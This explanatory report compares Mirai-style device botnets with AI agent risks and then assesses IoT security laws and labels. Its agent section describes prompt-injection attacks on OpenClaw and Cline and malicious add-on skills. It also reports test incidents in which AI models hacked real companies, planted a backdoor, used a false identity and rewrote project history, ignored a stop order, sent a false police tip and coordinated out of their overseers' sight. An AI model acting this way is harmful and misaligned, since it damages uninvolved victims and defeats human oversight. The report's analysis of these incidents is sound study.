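The calculation depends on the number of devices, which is uncertain. To produce 623 gigabits per second, each of 24,000 devices would have had to send about 26 megabits per second, which was a lot for a home connection in 2016. Google recorded nearly 159,000 addresses in another Mirai attack on the same site four days later. If that many devices took part in the first attack, the harm to others was about $19 per device instead of $125. Estimates of the size of whole botnets also vary widely. KrebsOnSecurity estimated that Mirai had more than 600,000 devices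 in September 2016, over twice as many as Antonakakis and colleagues measured. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, by Yoachimik and Pacheco, gave only a range for Aisuru, between one and four million devices.

One maker could also have prevented less harm than the average harm per device implies. Mirai had at least 200,000 devices available, so if a single brand had secured 5,000 cameras, the attacker could have used 5,000 others and Krebs's site would still have gone down. A maker could reasonably conclude that fixing its own products would hardly reduce the danger to strangers. The attack would have become much weaker only if most makers had fixed their devices, and each could save money by leaving that to the others.

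## Have widely used agents caused comparable harm?

As far as public reports up to early December 2026 show, nothing on Mirai's scale has happened to AI agents. No attacker is reported to have taken over hundreds of thousands of users' agents and turned them on a common target. Agents have done damage, but most of the serious confirmed cases happened in tests of large companies' models, with no attacker involved. The closest parallel to the cheap cameras is OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own machines.

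### How OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw, an AI agent released in November 2025, spread quickly early the next year. Its owner connects it to email, files and chat apps, and it acts without waiting for each request. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, explains that the agent is meant to run locally or behind a protected connection. But many installations were open to the whole internet. Censys counted more than 21,000 of them on January 31, 2026. A week earlier there were about 1,000, according to Bhardwaj's *220,000+ OpenClaw Instances Are Exposed. Here's How to Check Yours*.

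A badly configured installation can give a stranger access to nearly everything the agent has. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, warned that an intruder could read stored passwords and months of private messages, write to contacts in the owner's name, and filter what the owner sees.

Counts of exposed OpenClaw instances kept rising, although each company counted differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214. Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear* attributes a count of at least 220,000 to SecurityScorecard, but Bhardwaj attributes that figure to another company, Penligent, and gives SecurityScorecard's count as 135,000. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents, cites reports of more than 500,000.

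Criminals also used the marketplace for OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, to distribute malware. A podcast from DShield, a network that monitors attacks, describes an audit of all 2,800 skills available at the time. The audit found about 340 malicious skills, some 320 of them from a single campaign to install data-stealing software. In *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported more in June, including two that stole data from Macs. These reports don't count how many people installed the malicious skills.

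The best-known accident did not involve an attacker. In late February, Summer Yue, who leads safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting the messages in her inbox. She sent an order to stop from her phone, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer. Her instruction to confirm was only part of the model's text input, so nothing forced the model to follow it. A permission limit in the wrapper would have blocked the deletions regardless of the model's output.

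OpenClaw's defences had improved by August. ClawBeat's *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* (2026) summarises a test in which the agent marked outside text as untrusted and tried to detect hidden instructions. Many direct attempts at prompt injection failed, but the testers eventually succeeded by an indirect route. The agent ran on one of OpenAI's leading models, which may partly explain why the direct attempts failed.

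Software updates don't help owners who never install them. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker take control of an agent if its owner clicked a malicious link. Bhardwaj reports that many installations remained vulnerable. *ASTELD* counts more than 100 security advisories within five months of OpenClaw becoming popular, which could reflect careless code, close scrutiny or both.

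### Exposure and confirmed loss

The exposure counts measure how many OpenClaw installations were reachable, whereas Mirai's 600,000 devices were already under an attacker's control. Of the 40,214 installations SecurityScorecard counted, it judged 63%, or about 25,000, vulnerable and linked 549, or about 1.4%, to earlier breach activity. That link doesn't establish that an intruder got in through OpenClaw.

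*ASTELD* cites much lower rates of vulnerability. Of the 500,000 installations, more than 30,000 (about 6%) had serious security risks and more than 15,000 (about 3%) were directly exploitable. Some owners may have installed fixes in the meantime, but the gap is so large that the researchers probably also used different definitions. The counts can also understate the danger, since the malicious link could reach agents that no internet scan would find.

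The largest confirmed compromise involved Cline, an AI programming assistant. Cline's developers used an AI model to sort incoming problem reports. In January 2026, according to Krebs on Security, an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a report, exploited several other weaknesses and got a malicious package into an official update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of machines without their owners' consent. The attack spread through a trusted supplier, so owners who had secured their own machines were at risk too. But it was at most about a hundredth the size of Mirai, and Krebs on Security doesn't report what the attacker did with the machines, if anything.

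Another case at Meta shows that exposing data doesn't always lead to loss. An internal agent that Meta called similar to OpenClaw gave an employee bad technical advice, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they weren't authorized to access. Meta told Bonifield, a reporter at The Verge, that nobody had mishandled user data.

No published figure gives the total losses of OpenClaw users. The number of thefts could be well above the confirmed number, because an agent still works after a thief has used it to copy passwords, so the owner may not notice.

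### Agents as tools for attackers

Some criminals have used agents to help build botnets, which is different from building botnets out of other people's agents. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet that breaks into badly secured servers, spreads to others within reach and gives its operators an AI agent to direct through the messaging app Telegram. The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026) identifies the agent as Hermes. The attackers installed the agent themselves rather than taking over one that its users had left open to intruders.

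In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* that a man got Google's programming agent to help him by claiming to be an authorised security tester. Krebs on Security describes a larger operation, in which an apparently unskilled attacker used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries. When he met good defences, he moved on to easier targets. Many of the weaknesses he exploited were old, such as weak passwords, so the security of ordinary devices still matters when the attacker has an agent.

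### Incidents at large AI companies

Some of the richest companies in the field disclosed worse conduct by their own agents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each model was taking a hacking test in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from another machine. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard for such tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

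In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in the public library that people use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the code, and the model used login details leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model stopped after identifying its targets as real. The victims had no part in the tests, so their losses were external costs.

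Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. It then reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model continued until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to misalignment, saying the models explained away inconvenient evidence and pursued their task recklessly. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

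Google and Meta confirmed similar cases. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini guessed a password in one run and used exposed login details in two others. Google says the model did no damage and stopped when it recognised real companies. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that Meta told CNN a testing contractor's error had given its Muse Spark model internet access. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, adds that the model altered the other company's systems.

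Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on in its own test of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. It spent 34 hours trying to plant a backdoor in an open-source project. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that when someone challenged the model, it used a false identity and rewrote the project's history. Anthropic's finding that Claude never tried to conceal its actions therefore applies only to the company's own four incidents.

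Cheap models also misbehaved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a case involving Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's small model. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

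Anthropic's instructions had ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Adding a rule against submitting forms would have cost nothing. The same set of disclosures includes a case in which the expensive Mythos 5 bypassed a fee for querying a state agency's database. Anthropic said the cases in the October report had "minimal real-world impact".

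### Does price matter, or do large companies look harder?

These incidents show that an expensive model from a well-funded company can do serious harm, but we can't infer from them how safe cheap agents are by comparison. In most of the worst cases, testers had told a model to hack something while its safeguards were off. Those conditions are very different from a customer asking an agent to book a hotel, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use.

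The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Few small makers could afford that, and the records of a self-hosted agent normally stay on its user's machine. Anthropic still missed one of the four incidents in its first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, and took 72 days to discover the false police tip.

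Suppose a large company finds and reports half of its agents' incidents, while a small maker finds and reports one in a hundred. If each has reported four incidents, the large company's agents have probably caused about eight and the small maker's about 400. These rates are invented, but differences in detection could easily hide a large difference in safety, or create the appearance of one.

Large companies don't always report promptly either. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reviewed its records only after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Google informed the three affected companies, but Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) reports that it told the public only after The Wall Street Journal approached it. Google didn't regard the episode as misalignment, so it saw no need to disclose it publicly. If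 companies apply different definitions, even the incidents they publish aren't comparable.

The record is therefore not enough to establish whether price matters. It suggests that incidents will be confirmed first at companies that keep records and employ people to read them. A cheap agent may have no known incidents because it is safe or because its maker never checked.

### Agents and botnets compared

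| | Device botnets | AI agents so far |
|---|---|---|
| Number in use | About 600,000 hijacked by Mirai, over two million by Kimwolf | Up to 500,000 or more exposed OpenClaw installations; thousands of machines in the largest known compromise |
| Ease of takeover | Often a factory password | Open control panels, malicious add-ons, planted text |
| Shared weaknesses | The same firmware under many brands | The same model, wrapper, add-ons or set-up |
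| What one unit can do | Send traffic or pass it on | Read files, use accounts, spend money, write and run programs |
| Ease of shutdown | Hard, since devices stay vulnerable | Easier through a model provider or host, hard with a downloaded model |

There are already enough agents for a large botnet, but their number is hard to establish because registrations are a poor measure of how many agents people use. Krebs on Security reports that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week. They had posted just over 100,000 messages, about one for every 15 agents, so most had apparently never posted.

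Taking over an agent by prompt injection is less reliable than guessing a camera's password. In the public hijacking contest, at most 8.5% of attempts succeeded against any of the five models compared earlier. A successful injection may also last for only one task, whereas a password gives the attacker control of the whole device. Flaws in an agent's ordinary software are more like the flaws in cameras, because an attacker who gets control of OpenClaw through its control panel doesn't need prompt injection.

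Weaknesses that many products share could make agents much easier to take over. Cawley (2026), in *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked*, reports that researchers found nine popular AI tools open to the same attack, which exploits models' tendency to make things up. The researchers warned that it could create large botnets, though this was a research finding, not an attack on the public. SiliconANGLE (2026) also reports that exposed OpenClaw installations were concentrated at large cloud companies, which suggested that people were copying the same insecure set-ups.

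One hijacked agent can do far more harm than one hijacked camera. An attacker needs thousands of cameras to flood a website, but a single agent can empty an inbox or send its owner's passwords to a stranger. Some of agents' abilities are still unused. Gizmodo cites a finding that only 3% of agents' shopping-related activity in 2025 involved checkout or payment, and most agents need human approval to buy anything.

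An attacker who misuses a hijacked agent's model also adds to the owner's bill, by about $5 for a task the size of the Lisbon trip run with Claude Fable 5.1. The owner might notice that sooner than a camera's owner would notice a little extra electricity use. But an attacker who wants only the machine the agent runs on can avoid this charge by not using the model. Machines at cloud companies usually have fast connections, so they could also be useful for flooding websites with traffic.

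Agents differ most from cameras in how they can be shut down. Model providers have the central control described earlier, and a cloud company can disconnect a server. After its October report, Anthropic said it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which covered every model in them with one decision. But a provider first has to distinguish hijacked agents from ordinary ones, and an agent that reads email and sends files may look normal even when it is doing so for a thief. If the agent runs at home on a downloaded model, only its owner can stop it, perhaps by running to the computer, as Yue did.

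### Failing together without an attacker

Unlike a botnet, which needs someone to direct it, agents built on the same model can fail together without any instruction, because they are likely to misread the same situation in the same way. If a booking website redesigned its cancellation page, for example, thousands of agents working for otherwise unrelated users might press the wrong button that morning.

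Suppose that 100,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of making a certain mistake on a given day. On average, 100 will make it. With *N* agents and a probability *p*, the standard deviation of that number is √(*N·p·(1 − p)*) if the mistakes are independent. This comes to about 10, so the daily total would nearly always be between 70 and 130. If any two agents' mistakes have a correlation *ρ*, the standard deviation becomes

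√(*N·p·(1 − p)·(1 + (N − 1)·ρ)*).

If the correlation between agents' failures, *ρ*, is only 0.01, the standard deviation of daily failures is about 316. The average is still 100, so there must be many days with few failures and a few days with hundreds or thousands. If the agents were perfectly correlated, no agent would fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 100,000 would fail on the other day.

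A company that judged its agents by an ordinary week would see almost no sign of this. Errors that all happen on one day could also do more harm than the same number spread over many days. A bank can correct 100 mistaken payments a day, but 100,000 in one morning might overwhelm its staff, and refunding them might bankrupt a small agent maker.

In a small example from Anthropic's tests, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company because the model assumed each time that a company with the right name must be part of the exercise. Repeating the test didn't average out the error. Deployed agents should be less alike than those four runs, since they have different users, tools and memories, but how strongly their mistakes are correlated is unknown.

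A shared supplier can cause the same problem in models that different companies trained separately. According to Willison (2026), the testing contractor Irregular was involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, although the cases differed in detail. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agent found its own way onto the internet through an unknown flaw. Irregular said, according to Xinhua, that a fictional company's name matched a real internet domain and that some tests had internet access by mistake.

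Agents can also make one another's behaviour worse. Fortune reports that before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models used an internal message board to help each other with tasks, without the company's knowledge. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, argues that separately run personal agents connected by email and shared documents have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Green is warning about what could happen and doesn't say that such a worm is already spreading among personal agents.

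Ordinary misunderstandings between agents may be enough to cause losses. In *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), agents ran simulated businesses that traded with one another. Many went bankrupt because the agents failed to coordinate, and the pressure to recover the money could push agents towards harmful choices. Real businesses have staff and banks that might step in earlier, so the simulation probably overstates how often this would happen.

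An agent maker could reduce shared failures by having a model from another provider check risky actions. That would help only where the two models make different mistakes, and the maker would have to pay for each check.

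## Did minimum-security laws for devices work?

Minimum-security laws have probably led more makers of connected devices to publish a way to report security flaws. It is much less clear whether they have made the devices harder to hijack. Most of the evidence comes from Britain, whose law took effect in April 2024. That evidence mainly covers what makers put on their websites, not what happens to devices in people's homes.

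### From advice to law

The British government began with an advisory code of practice, published in March 2018, which gave makers of consumer devices 13 guidelines. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and into the European standard EN 303 645 in June 2020. The first three of the standard's 13 provisions are to stop using shared default passwords, handle reports of flaws and keep software updated. The other ten cover stored keys, encrypted communication, unnecessary openings for attackers, tampering with software, personal data, outages, usage records that might reveal an attack, deletion of users' data, simple installation and checks on incoming data.

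Nobody had to follow either document, and many makers didn't. The security consultancy Copper Horse has checked every year since 2018 whether makers of popular devices have a vulnerability disclosure policy, a published way for outsiders to report a flaw and learn when to expect an answer. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9.7% of makers offered a way to report flaws in 2018 and 24% in 2023. Cost can't have been the main obstacle, since RSM UK Consulting had put the average cost of setting one up at under £2,000.

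Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act became law in December 2022, and its security duties took effect on 29 April 2024. DSIT calls it the world's first legislation on the security of consumer devices, although California has had a law since 2020. The PSTI regime turned the top three guidelines of the 2018 code into legal duties but weakened two of them.

The first duty bans shared default passwords. Each device must have its own password or let the user choose one, and makers can't generate these passwords by counting upwards from one device to the next. The second duty is to publish a contact for reporting flaws and to state when the person reporting will get an acknowledgement and updates. The third is to publish a support period, the minimum time the maker promises to provide security updates. The law doesn't say how long it must be, so a maker can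 legally offer very short support as long as it tells buyers.

Importers and shops have duties too. The official guidance, *Regulations*, counts any company that sells another firm's product under its own name as a manufacturer. A brand that buys finished cameras from a factory is therefore responsible for their passwords, which closes one of the gaps that had let makers bear little of the harm. Each product must come with a statement of compliance, but the maker writes it. The rules exclude medical devices, most laptops and, since February 2025, most road vehicles.

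A company that breaks the rules can face a penalty of up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 for each day the breach continues. The government can also stop sales and order recalls.

### Other countries' rules

| Rules | Start date | What makers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 327 | January 1, 2020 | Provide "reasonable" security features |
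| Britain's PSTI regime | April 29, 2024 | Meet the three duties |
| EU radio equipment rules | August 1, 2025 | Protect networks and personal data, and guard against fraud |
| Australia's 2025 rules | March 4, 2026 | Meet much the same three duties |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | September 11, 2026 for reporting, December 11, 2027 for most other duties | Build in security, fix flaws and report attacks |

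SB 327 is vague about most things but specific about passwords. If people can log in to a device from outside its local network, the maker satisfies the law by giving each unit a unique password or by making the user set a new login before first use. Only public lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law, so a company in Dyn's position still can't use it to sue a camera maker. Schneier had asked Congress to allow such suits.

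Australia's rules apply only to devices made on or after the start date, while Britain's applied to anything still on sale, including stock that makers had already shipped. Makers told DSIT's researchers they might have to scrap some of that stock. The British approach removes insecure products from shops sooner, but it can waste goods that would cost too much to fix.

The Cyber Resilience Act is much more demanding. It covers a broad range of hardware and software that connects to another device or network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Makers must ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. They must provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Breaking the main requirements can cost a company €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU plans to repeal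 the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment on the day these duties begin.

In January 2026, makers were still unsure how to comply. Panesar and colleagues consulted experts, including some who had helped to write the standards, and found that they disagreed about what the Act required on vulnerability disclosure. Some experts confused reports that researchers send to makers with reports that makers send to governments. The draft standard also lets a maker take reports of flaws at its customer service address, which Panesar and colleagues call historically disastrous for researchers.

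The reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the steps. A maker that learns of criminals exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix being available. For other severe security incidents, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Makers send these reports to ENISA and to the cyber emergency teams of the countries where the product is sold.

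So far, these duties have produced a working reporting system but little evidence about devices. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported in September that the platform was live. Makers' reports could eventually show which products criminals are attacking, which would be better evidence about harm than a count of policies. But the 24-hour reporting period starts only when the maker becomes aware of an attack. A maker that never looks for attacks would have little to report, so its products could seem safer than those of a more diligent rival.

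### How many makers comply

DSIT's survey ran just before the British deadline, from November 2023 to April 2024. The 33 makers who took part described their own progress.

| Duty | Already met for all products | Same, leaving out makers who called the duty irrelevant | Expected to be ready by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared default passwords | 52% | 63% | 85% |
| Contact for reporting flaws | 58% | 59% | 85% |
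| Stated support period | 27% | 35% | 88% |

The 33 makers surveyed were only 8% of the 394 on the researchers' list. Of the 33, 58% said they met the duty to provide a contact for reporting flaws. The share among all 394 could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the others had a contact, to 96%, if all of them did. The researchers therefore also looked for public evidence from 70 companies, and only about a third showed that they met this duty. The makers who took part in the survey were probably better than average, or they judged themselves generously.

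The researchers couldn't tell whether 34 of the 70 companies (49%) had published anything about the support period. This duty is meant to inform shoppers, who would presumably struggle to find the information too. Makers struggled with the duty partly because of their long supply chains.

Copper Horse's researchers do their own search for the policies, so the figures don't depend on makers' answers. They build their list of makers from the best-selling connected products at retailers around the world. By 2025 the list included 491 makers.

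| Year | Makers with a way to report flaws |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

Fewer makers pass Copper Horse's stricter test, which, like the British law, also requires some information about when a person reporting a flaw will hear back. In 2025, 27.7% of makers passed, up from 21.2% a year earlier. The rest aren't necessarily breaking the law, since the list is global and some of them may not sell in Britain.

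Progress varies widely by product. Seven of the eight television makers had a policy in 2025, as did 81% of makers of Wi-Fi and networking equipment. The figure was only 33% for home security products, which include the kind of camera Mirai hijacked, and 20% for health and fitness devices. Among 48 makers of connected equipment for businesses, 92% had a policy. Business customers can ask about security before they buy, which may explain much of the higher rate.

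### What the law caused

The largest rise in Copper Horse's series, from 24.0% to 35.6%, came in the year the British law took effect, but the share had already grown by an average of 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022. At that rate, it would have reached 40.2% in 2025, almost exactly the actual figure, so on this estimate the law added almost nothing.

Starting from 2023 gives a different answer. Copper Horse greatly expanded its list that year, and the share fell because the added makers were less likely to have policies. Copper Horse's forecast for 2025 then dropped below 35%, and the actual figure was more than five percentage points above that. The law's effect could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to more than five points, depending on the starting year. Panesar and colleagues conclude that the upward trend has continued without accelerating, which they find concerning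 given how many new laws there are.

Companies joining and leaving the list also affect the figures. Between 2024 and 2025, the researchers added 68 makers and removed 35 that had stopped selling connected devices or whose websites had disappeared. The published counts imply that almost none of the 35 had a policy, so removing them would alone have raised the share from 35.6% to about 38.5%. About 20 more of the 423 remaining makers then had a policy, which raised the share to 43.3%. Only 16 of the 68 new makers had one, and adding them lowered the share to 40.5%, offsetting more than half of the remaining makers' gain.

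There is also no good control group. A maker that publishes a policy because of British law usually puts it on a public website, so the law can change the figures for countries without such a law. Copper Horse's checks on retailers show how hard this makes comparisons. Each year the researchers note the brands of the most popular connected products in each shop and look up whether the makers have policies.

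| Location of shops | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| Other European countries | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| United States | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

The share rose most in the United States, which has no national law like Britain's. This could mean that the British law had little effect, or that it affected brands everywhere. But much of the American rise may come from a change in sampling. In 2025 the researchers looked at no more than 15 makers per shop, which cut Walmart's sample from 29 to 15 and Best Buy's from 23 to 15. If the most popular brands are more likely to have policies, the smaller samples alone would have raised the share. At Target, the only one of the three American shops whose sample didn't shrink, the share rose just from 67% to 73%.

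The content of the policies is better evidence that the law had an effect. The share of makers passing the stricter test more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. Of the 24 makers that added a policy between 2024 and 2025, 20 included a timeline for replies. Some policies mention the British law by name, and others are in the legal compliance section of a website, where a researcher is unlikely to look. The law explains these details much better than a general improvement in the industry would.

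Bad publicity can also change makers' behaviour. The American consumer group Consumer Reports checked 75 makers of smart-home devices two years in a row. Its report *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* (2025) found that the number without a security contact fell from 21 to 10. Several companies confirmed that they had added one after the group published its first results. But the number with a formal disclosure policy stayed at 51, so naming companies seems to have led them to add contacts more readily than formal policies.

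Even determining whether a company has a policy can be difficult. Consumer Reports listed Ecobee, Aqara, TP-Link and Belkin's Wemo brand among the companies without a formal policy in 2025. Copper Horse's report for the same year lists Ecobee, Aqara, TP-Link and Belkin as passing both parts of its test. The companies may have added policies between the two checks, or the researchers may have used different standards for what counts as a policy.

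### Enforcement so far

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), Britain's product regulator, enforces the PSTI regime. It doesn't appear to have publicly penalised anyone under the regime in the first two years. Its half-yearly lists of enforcement actions from April 2024 to March 2026 contain more than two dozen entries, covering products such as plywood, safety glass, stoves and toy water balloons. None concerns the security of a connected device. OPSS publishes actions according to its own enforcement policy, so it could have taken some that aren't on the lists.

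According to the *Delivery Report 2025/26* from OPSS, the regulator, it completed over 100 product assessments that year and looked at more than 200 makers' disclosure policies. It bought smart locks, thermostats and children's devices to test against the three duties. It helped companies correct the problems it found, and described the year's work as partly "building evidence for future enforcement". The report doesn't give the number of products that failed.

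OPSS is tougher in other fields. In the same report, it describes unannounced inspections of 28 manufacturers of toughened glass, none of which could at first produce the correct paperwork. It issued nine prohibition notices banning sales of some products. OPSS also prosecuted the yacht maker Sunseeker over timber imports, and a court fined the company £240,000 in November 2024. Glass that breaks dangerously is a more urgent problem than a missing web page, and the device law is newer, which may explain the difference.

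The effect of gentle enforcement depends on what makers expect to happen later. RSM UK Consulting estimated that telling buyers about support periods would cost the average maker £17,631 a year. A maker facing a £10 million fine for breaking the rule would expect to save money by complying if it thought the yearly chance of being fined was above 0.18%. For a £100,000 fine, which is more realistic for a small firm, the chance would have to be above 18%. Each year without a published penalty makes it harder for makers to believe the chance is that high.

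Some makers may also have relied on nobody checking their statements of compliance. IASME's *One Year On* (2025) says checks found the statements had "varying degrees of reliability". IASME sells security certification, so it benefits from doubts about makers' own claims. But a company's statement about itself is weak evidence anyway, and the law doesn't require anyone else to verify it.

IoT Security Foundation's *UK DDCMS* (2026) announced an August meeting where businesses could tell officials about the law's costs and effects, as part of the government's interim review. The review could provide the first official compliance rate based on more than 33 volunteers.

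### Why off-brand goods escape

In Copper Horse's British sample for 2025, every brand checked at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a disclosure policy. At Amazon's British site, nine of 15 brands did, the lowest share of any shop in the study.

Currys has good reason to check its suppliers, because it has legal duties of its own and regulators can easily reach it. A marketplace that only displays other companies' listings is harder to classify under a law written for makers, importers and distributors. If an overseas seller posts a camera directly to a British buyer, there may be no British importer or shop in the chain. The maker is still breaking the law if the camera has a shared default password, but a fine is hard to collect from a small company abroad.

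Sometimes the maker is hard to identify, and a penalty hardly threatens a brand that can start again under another name. Copper Horse's researchers found a vehicle tracker on Walmart's site that had no brand at all, although such a device can record everywhere its owner drives. Another product was branded Teewix, but the Teewix website sold trousers. Both the tracker listing and the Teewix site have since disappeared. The researchers couldn't find the headquarters of nine makers on their list.

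Checks at the Irish border suggest that some sellers ignore product rules altogether. The *Product Safety Unit Annual Report 2025* from ComReg, Ireland's communications regulator, states that inspectors checked 10,318 products and found 63% non-compliant. Of those that failed, 78% lacked the CE mark, the label that products need for sale in the EU. Location trackers were the most common non-compliant products. The checks covered general rules for radio and electrical equipment, not cybersecurity, and inspectors presumably targeted suspicious shipments, so 63% isn't the failure rate for all imports. But a seller who omits a required label is unlikely to pay for security updates.

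Regulators can get dangerous products off marketplaces. OPSS reports that its pressure led platforms to remove tens of thousands of potentially unsafe baby products. In September 2025, OPSS treated the marketplace OnBuy as a distributor under general safety law and ordered it to withdraw bottle holders that let babies feed without an adult. An inspector can recognise such a product from its photograph, but someone has to buy a camera and try to log in to find out whether it has a shared default password.

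Britain is considering stricter rules that would hold marketplaces to the same safety standards as ordinary shops. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gave ministers the power to set them, and the Department for Business and Trade consulted on a new product safety framework from March to June 2026. If the rules extend to device security, Amazon would have the same reason as Currys to turn away brands without a disclosure policy. But sales may move elsewhere. Panesar and colleagues note that Copper Horse doesn't yet check Temu, and that influencers on TikTok Shop can sell a maker's devices directly to their followers.

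Shoppers are unlikely to solve the problem themselves. In research that OPSS commissioned from YouGov, almost half of respondents had no clear or accurate idea what an online marketplace was. They chose where to buy mainly by price, convenience and reviews, and many assumed that anything on sale there was safe. Security labels are meant to help such buyers, but if labels are voluntary, a careless seller can go without one.

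Panesar and colleagues suggest that the remaining problem lies in a "long tail" of little-known makers that may account for far fewer sales. That would mean most buyers are better protected than the 40.5% figure suggests. But even a small share of insecure devices can endanger other people. DSIT cites an estimate of nine connected devices per British household, or about 250 million nationwide. If only 1% of them were insecure off-brand goods, an attacker could target 2.5 million devices, more than Kimwolf's two million or so. Kimwolf's unofficial television boxes are the kind of product that a law aimed at identifiable makers is most likely to miss.

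### Whether the laws prevent infections

Makers can comply fully and still sell devices that attackers can hijack. The password ban would have stopped Mirai's original method, but not the later methods of Mirai and Kimwolf. A contact for reporting flaws helps only if the maker fixes them. The fitness company Peloton and the barbecue maker Weber passed Copper Horse's stricter test in 2025. But according to HackerOne, which handles their reports, Peloton met the recommended response times for only 11% of reports and Weber for 33%.

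The health-device maker Qardio also passed. It had stopped shipping products in late 2024, although customers said it was still taking payments until August 2025. Researchers had also found several flaws in its apps and its blood pressure monitor. Copper Horse learned of the closure only after it had finished collecting data. Tefal, by contrast, failed because the link to a disclosure policy given in its manuals had stopped working.

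Even an effective law would take years to reduce infections, because it doesn't replace the devices people already own. If cameras last ten years and sales are steady, only about a quarter of those in use in Britain in December 2026 were bought after the law took effect. With a five-year life, it would be about half. Botnets are also international. A British law helps in countries such as Brazil and Vietnam, where Mirai infected many devices, only if makers also improve the models they sell there.

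For the same reasons, the record attacks of 2025 don't prove that the British law failed. Arrests and patches also affect botnets, so even a decline in attacks wouldn't have proved that the law worked. The British government assumed that the law would halve cyber crimes involving these devices. The surveys by DSIT, Copper Horse and Consumer Reports can't test that assumption, because they counted passwords, contacts and policies, not hijacked devices.

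A better test would compare infection rates for device models that went on sale before and after April 2024, both in Britain and in countries without such a law. If new models improved more in Britain than elsewhere, the law would be a likely cause. Researchers would need to identify infected devices much more reliably than the Mirai researchers could. The comparison would also miss part of the benefit if makers sold the same improved camera in every country.

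## Do security labels change what people buy and what makers build?

A security label shows buyers that a product has met a stated security standard. Minimum-security laws are meant to keep the worst products off the shelves, while labels are meant to reward makers who do better. In experiments, people chose labelled devices more often and accepted higher prices for them. But most of those purchases were hypothetical, and the main American label hasn't reached shops.

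### How a label should work

An accurate label lets shoppers see which camera is more secure. They will then pay more for that camera, and its maker can recover the cost of the extra security.

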